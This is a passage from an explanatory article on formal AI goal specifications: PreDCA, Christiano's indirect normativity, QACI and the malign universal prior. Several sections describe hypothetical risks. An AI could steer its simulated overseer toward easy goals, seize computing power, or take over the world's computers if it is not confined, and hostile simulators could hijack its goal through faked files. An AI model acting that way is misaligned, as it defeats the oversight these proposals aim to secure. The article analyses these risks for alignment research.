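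Kosoy later hoped to do without most of the classification. She conjectures that two agents of this kind would come to have the same beliefs if they lived in the same universe, each saw what the other saw, and they started from similar priors. The AI would then believe it was in a simulation only if its user should believe so. She isn't sure whether the conjecture also requires the agents to have similar goals. If it does, the argument may be circular, because the AI needs correct beliefs about its user to acquire the user's goals.

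PreDCA's successor is Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy now calls Computational Superimitation. Like PreDCA, it has the AI identify its user and pursue the user's goal more capably than the user can. Monotonicity was a particular problem for this plan because an AI limited to monotonic goals would attribute such goals to people who don't have them. Kosoy therefore considered a variant in which the user's actions and observations have a special status in every hypothesis and the goal may depend on them freely. This brings back bridge rules for the user, and with them some unlikely simulation hypotheses. Kosoy argues that the user would find the same hypotheses convincing, so the AI and the user would at least agree.

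When Kosoy proposed PreDCA, she had no concrete plan for building the classifier. Another weakness she listed is that once the AI is confident it has found its user, it will defer to that person only as far as the goal it has inferred for them requires. An AI that infers its user likes cold Sundays might ignore a Sunday request to turn on the heating.

The theory also lacks proofs that such agents would learn. Kosoy thinks an agent can't in general learn which physical universe it is in by experiment, because some experiments have irreversible consequences. She proposes that it learn about computations instead, by running simulations before it acts. To let the agent experiment freely, her definition ignores the side effects of these simulations, including any harm to people inside them, even though the agent is meant to care about which computations the universe runs. Ogren similarly suggests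 that an agent might disregard such harm in simulations run on a single trusted computer.

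## A goal defined by what a person would answer

Kosoy's PreDCA infers a person's goal from their actions. Designers could instead define an AI's goal as whatever a particular person would answer after thinking for long enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this strategy indirect normativity. It lets designers define a goal precisely without knowing what it is. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining a number as "how many primes there are below $2^{2^{100}}$", which is easy to write down but very hard to work out.

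### Christiano's simulated person

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what he believed was the first precise statement of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

The definition has two parts. The first, $H$, is a mathematical description of one person's brain. The designers record data about the brain, for example by neuroimaging, and define $H$ as the simplest model that accounts for the data. A brute-force search through all possible models would find $H$, but nobody has to carry out the search. The second, $T$, is an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory that the simulated person can use. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a summary of the proposal, suggests that the person would first create pleasant surroundings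 and some colleagues, who might be copies of the person or people from simulated worlds like Earth. They could then think for as long as they liked. In the end, the person outputs a number, which the AI tries to maximize.

$H$ and $T$ already determine the number, so the AI can influence it only as agents in Newcomb's problem influence programs with no inputs. Suppose the person decides that what matters is a warm bedroom. They write a program that simulates our universe, including the AI, and outputs 1 if the bedroom is warm at seven and 0 if it isn't. The number then depends on what the AI does, so the AI heats the bedroom. If the person had output 0.7 instead, the AI would have had no reason to prefer one action over another.

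This kind of influence could also corrupt the person's thinking. If the person simulates the AI while still deciding what to value, the AI might steer them toward a goal that is easy to achieve. One reply in the discussion is that the person shouldn't run or listen to the AI until they understand enough to do so safely.

The AI can reason about $H$ and $T$ without running them, just as we don't need to simulate a decent person's brain to be fairly sure they would oppose torture. But it may not be able to draw every conclusion we can. One participant imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. A brute-force search would recover the data, so the definition would still refer to the same person. We could tell that this person would oppose torture, but the AI couldn't learn that from the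 hash. Someone replied that the AI could ask people, but it would first have to know what to ask about.

An AI that doesn't yet know what the person would say also has a reason to acquire more computing power to find out. It could do a lot of damage before learning that the person would object.

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011), which appeared four months before the proposal, discusses what can go wrong when designers pick out a person by looking for the simplest model of their behaviour. If the universe follows short deterministic laws, the shortest model may be a simulation of the whole universe. That might take only 800 bits, whereas a direct description of a brain could take trillions. But nobody in our universe has ever used a computer with unlimited speed and memory, so the simulation doesn't determine what the person would do with one. The designers would also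 have to specify how to change the simulated universe so that the person gets a new input.

### A file that could have been different

Tamsin Leake, who founded the research organisation Orthogonal, addresses this difficulty with a proposal called the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. It uses files that a real person reads and writes on an ordinary computer, so it doesn't need a brain scan. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* argues that such files are easier to refer to than diamonds. The drawback is that the person who answers gets all the power, so if that person wanted diamonds, QACI would produce a diamond maximiser.

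Leake and Persson worked out the mathematics. Before starting the AI, the designers store a large file $q$, the question, on a computer. It can consist of random data, because its job is to be unique. Somebody opens the file, works for perhaps a day, and saves a reply. The designers also keep one file from before the question and one from after it, which might contain the AI's code, an explanation of the plan and a copy of Wikipedia. These two files help to identify our world. The following calculation, which nobody carries out in full, defines the AI's goal:

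1. Take every possible starting state of a universe, with more weight for simpler ones, and run it forward on a universal quantum computer.
2. Find the three files in each universe, and require the later file to come after the question.
3. Replace $q$ with another file of the same length, such as the sentence "return a good scoring of actions" followed by zeros.
4. Run the altered universe forward and find the person's reply.
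5. Interpret the reply as a formula for a function $u$ that gives every possible action a score from 0 to 1.
6. Combine the scores from all the universes and locations.

If the designers combine scores by averaging, the score of an action $a$ is

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_h w(h) \sum_u P_h(u)\,u(a),$$

where each $h$ is a hypothesis about which universe is ours and where the files are in it, $w(h)$ is its weight, and $P_h(u)$ is the share of replies under $h$ that give the function $u$.

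The AI returns one action with as high a score as it can find, then stops. Leake expects this action to be a command that builds and starts a better AI. To choose it, the AI has to guess about a calculation it can't do, but people do this too. We don't have to simulate the universe from the beginning to guess whether someone in the next room is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle.

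QACI scores actions rather than worlds. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano is unsure whether maximising a score for actions is a satisfactory substitute for maximising the expected utility of the world. Leake and Persson considered having the person return a utility function but saw no advantage in it.

### Asking the same person again

A day isn't long enough to work out what an AI should do with the world, but the person's reply is a formula, and it can refer to what they would have answered in a different situation. The person can write some notes and reply, in mathematical form, "use whatever I would have answered if the file had contained these notes". In that situation, the same person opens the file on the same morning, finds the notes, and continues the work. Ten thousand such rounds would amount to about 27 years of work, though the person would age no more than a day in any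 of them. The person can also refer to several such hypothetical answers in one reply and combine them.

Some replies can't be evaluated. For example, the person might answer a yes-or-no question with "the opposite of my answer to this question". Leake and Persson discard any reply that doesn't evaluate properly, but one critic pointed out that identifying such replies is itself a problem. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a formal language of this kind can't define truth for all its own sentences. The language of the replies therefore has to be weaker than the language that defines QACI, which makes it harder for a reply to refer to QACI itself.

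Christiano's proposal has a similar weakness, because the simulated person might accidentally start a program that never stops. A time limit of a million years per program would prevent this, but the person then couldn't run longer programs on purpose.

### Finding a file in a universe

A universe's physics doesn't include files. To find a file $b$, Leake and Persson use pairs of programs, $f$ and $g$. The program $f$ takes the complete state $\omega$ of a universe at some moment and splits it into the file and everything else, which they call $\tau$. The program $g$ puts the two back together, possibly with a different file $b'$:

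$$f(\omega) = (b, \tau), \qquad f\big(g(b', \tau)\big) = (b', \tau) \ \text{ for every } b'.$$

Any pair that meets these conditions is a possible location. Its weight is proportional to

$$m(f,g)\;\delta(\omega)\;\cdot\;\text{average over } b' \text{ of } \frac{\text{shared past of } \omega \text{ and } g(b',\tau)}{\text{running time of } f \text{ and } g}.$$

Here $m(f,g)$ is larger for simpler programs, and $\delta(\omega)$ is larger for states closer in time to the start of the search. The fraction gives more weight to fast programs and to altered universes with histories like the original's.

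A universe whose state is a row of six bits shows how much depends on the choice of location. The first two bits are the file that the person reads, the next two are a backup that nobody reads, and the last two are for the reply. The person reads the file as a binary number and replies with the next number, going back to 00 after 11. The question is 10, so the row starts as 101000 and becomes 101011 after the reply.

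There are at least four ways to find the string 10 in the starting row. Suppose each extra bit in a location's description halves its weight, and the four descriptions take 5, 5, 7 and 9 bits. We now replace the question with 01, whose right answer is 10, or with 00, whose right answer is 01.

| Where the string is | Share of the weight | Reply when we insert 01 | Reply when we insert 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
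| In the file | 43% | 10 | 01 |
| In the backup | 43% | 11 | 11 |
| First bit from the file, second from the backup | 11% | 01 | 01 |
| In the file, read backwards with both bits flipped | 3% | 10 | 00 |

If we change the backup, the person still reads 10 and replies 11. Inserting 01 at the third location changes only the first bit of the file, so the person reads 00. The fourth is in the right place but uses the wrong code. It happens to work for 01, but when we insert 00, the person reads 11. Altogether, the right reply gets 46 per cent of the weight for one question and 54 per cent for the other.

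The condition about shared history can help with the backup. If the original bits came from a quantum measurement, a different result would have changed both the file and the backup. A universe with that result shares our past up to the measurement, whereas changing only one copy would require a later accident. A location that changes both copies together can therefore get more weight, and it leads to the right reply.

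The reply is harder to find than the question because nobody knows the reply in advance. If we insert 01 in the file, the row becomes 011010, whose pairs of neighbouring bits include three of the four possible replies (01, 11 and 10). Leake and Persson therefore require the person to sign the reply with a code calculated from both the reply and the question. The code has $2^{31}$ bits, about 268 megabytes, and is meant to require too much computation for the AI or the programs $f$ and $g$ to produce. A string that only looks like a reply doesn't have the right code. The signature also helps detect many wrong locations, since a person who read 10 will not sign an answer to 01.

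However, Leake and Persson then rescale the weights of the replies for each location of the question to add up to 1. They do this so that the right location doesn't lose influence if its reply is hard to find. But the rescaling also applies to wrong locations. If the only signed reply at a wrong location comes from an extremely complicated decoding program that produces the signature by itself, that reply gets the location's full weight.

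### Locations made on purpose

The wrong locations in the six-bit universe are accidents, but others could be created deliberately, because anyone who controls the place where the calculation finds the question can write the answer. A powerful civilisation might fill its part of the universe with copies of our files and fake people who give the answers it wants. If describing the real location takes 300 bits and describing one of the fakes takes 280, the fake gets about a million times as much weight. The AI's successors could do the same later in our own universe.

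Leake and Persson defend against copied files mainly by using the order of events in time. For each pair of programs, they count only the states with the highest $\delta(\omega)$, which is meant to select the file closest to the start of the search and exclude later copies. The question must also come before the second of the identifying files. These rules work less well against a civilisation in another universe that has its own copies of all three files than against an AI that makes its copies later. Unlike PreDCA, QACI has no test for hostile simulators.

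The danger is part of Christiano's more general argument about the universal prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that a short program can run a universe with simple laws, such as a Game of Life, for long enough that intelligent beings evolve and take control of much of it. The program also needs an output channel, such as one cell sampled at regular intervals, or whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. The inhabitants could control likely channels to imitate the data of someone elsewhere who uses the universal prior for important decisions, and later mislead that person.

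The inhabitants' program can have more weight than the true explanation of the data. Suppose the data come from a camera, and the true program needs 500 bits to specify our universe and 300 to find the camera in it. Suppose also that the other universe takes 400 bits and its output channel 50. If the inhabitants imitate $2^{60}$ different streams of data, about a billion billion, picking out ours takes another 60 bits. Their program then takes 510 bits and the true one 800, so theirs has $2^{290}$ times the weight. They have this advantage because they imitate only data on which important decisions depend, and few things in our universe are cameras that produce such data.

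One critic replied that the inhabitants don't know which part of their universe is the output channel, so their guesses can be no better than the prior itself and they will waste most of their effort. Christiano's side answered that the inhabitants could choose channels at random, and will use a better method if they can find one. Another critic argued that if many people have a use for predicting certain data, there must be a simple reason, which a program could use to find the data directly, without simulating a civilisation.

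The objection that nobody inside a program can compute the universal prior seems weaker. A reply to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* notes that the inhabitants only need an algorithm more efficient than the one they are trying to influence, and that most problems can be solved by algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency. The malign prior argument also doesn't depend on unlimited computation. A comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests studying a prior that covers only programs up to a certain length and running time. This prior is computable and has versions of the full prior's main guarantees.

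The post itself describes a more basic doubt. If the universal prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, perhaps we should believe it, in which case the supposed attack is just a correct prediction. The post's author used to hold this view but has since partly moved away from it.

QACI may be more vulnerable to misleading simulators than an ordinary predictor is. Simulators who want to mislead a predictor must keep predicting correctly, because they lose their weight after a mistake. QACI uses a fixed set of files and acts once, so simulators who have the right files never face another test.

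Averaging makes it worse, because even a small share of hostile weight can decide the outcome. Suppose that hypotheses with 90 per cent of the weight contain the real person, who gives one plan 0.6 and another 0.5. The remaining 10 per cent contain impostors, who give the first plan 0 and the second 1. The averages are

$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.54 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.55,$$

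so the AI chooses the impostors' plan. One critic suggested drawing a single hypothesis at random and following only that one. The AI would then follow the real person 90 per cent of the time, but the impostors would have complete control the rest of the time. Leake and Persson suggest a bargaining rule instead of an average, to make it harder for some scoring functions to threaten others. They weren't sure which rule to use.

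### Which person, and after how much thought

Even if the AI finds the right file, the answer depends on who writes it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists four decisions that Christiano's proposal leaves to the designers: whose brain to use, at what age, in what surroundings, and for how long. It objects that these are moral choices, though they look like technical details. For example, people are less generous and think less clearly when they are hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the simulation. But knowing what hunger is like may be part of why people care about those who suffer. Over centuries of simulated thought, such a small difference could change the result completely, unless almost everybody who thinks for long enough reaches the same conclusions.

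The designers want some changes of mind. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes people who learn more, consider more arguments and know themselves better. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a society. Someone who wants to ban green shoes for everybody's good might see a record of their own emotions and find that their motive was mostly bitterness towards the people who wear them.

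The simulated person's situation may also change their values in ways nobody wants. A person with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise that they were hypothetical, and Christiano expected his own views about hypothetical people to change if this happened to him. The person might spend eternity on entertainment, or conclude that morality is selfish and tell the AI to serve the simulated people instead of the real ones. One participant in the discussion thought it was far too hard for one person to keep their values stable while building a whole society.

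QACI avoids some of this, because each round starts with the same person in the same office and only the notes change. But an argument that misleads the person once will probably mislead them again when they read it in their notes.

Working out what people want from their behaviour is also risky, because the same behaviour can fit different preferences. Someone who never turns on the heating may like the cold, or may like warmth and be so irrational that they always do the opposite of what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, since the true one need not be the simplest. Asking the person avoids the problem because the AI only has to know what they would answer, though that answer may be mistaken.

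### Preferences that are vague or conflict

QACI requires a score for every action, but many people's preferences are too vague for that. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says that most approaches to alignment assume a utility or reward function models human preferences well, and questions this assumption.

Suppose somebody can't decide between a bedroom at 20 degrees for \$3 a night and one at 18 degrees for \$2. If this meant that the two were equally good, a bedroom at 20.5 degrees for \$3 would have to be better than the cheaper one. But the person may still be unable to decide. No utility function can represent this, because it always makes one option better or both equal. A set of utility functions can. Let

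$$u_k = \text{temperature} - k \times \text{cost}, \qquad 1 \le k \le 3,$$

and let the person prefer one option to another only if every function in the set agrees. The warmer room beats the cheaper one by $2 - k$ at 20 degrees and by $2.5 - k$ at 20.5 degrees, and both differences are positive for some values of $k$ and negative for others. At 22 degrees the difference is $4 - k$, which is always positive, so the person prefers the warmer room. This is a more accurate description of what the person wants, but the AI still has to set the thermostat when the functions disagree.

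Leake answers that the person doesn't have to settle such problems. They can give the highest scores to actions that create a helpful assistant, which would ask people what they want and accept correction. This works if the person can recognise such an action, and it lets people make the decisions about their own bedrooms.

Conflicts between people are harder to resolve by asking. If Alice wants the shared heating on and Bob wants it off, an assistant that asks both still needs a rule for deciding what to do. Designers could simulate many people and look for a consensus, as in Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition. They could also let one person invent the rule, as the person in Christiano's proposal might do after consulting a simulated community. Either way, somebody has to decide who takes part, and that decision may change the rule. The translation counts as faithful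 if the person answers exactly as the designers would have, even if most other people object.

### A definition without a system

In 2025 and 2026, QACI was still a mathematical definition and not a working system. Leake and Persson believed they had filled in most of the critical details, but they hadn't found a formal way to guarantee that the programs $f$ and $g$ never compute the computationally intensive signature. Their plan also needs an AI that can take a mathematical goal and make good guesses about it. Leake says this AI must be unable to affect the world except through the action it returns, because its only goal is the score and it would otherwise have a reason to take over the world's computers.

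Leake has also described a simpler version without the question file. As in Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation, the AI finds its user, whom it identifies as whatever is interacting with its computer.
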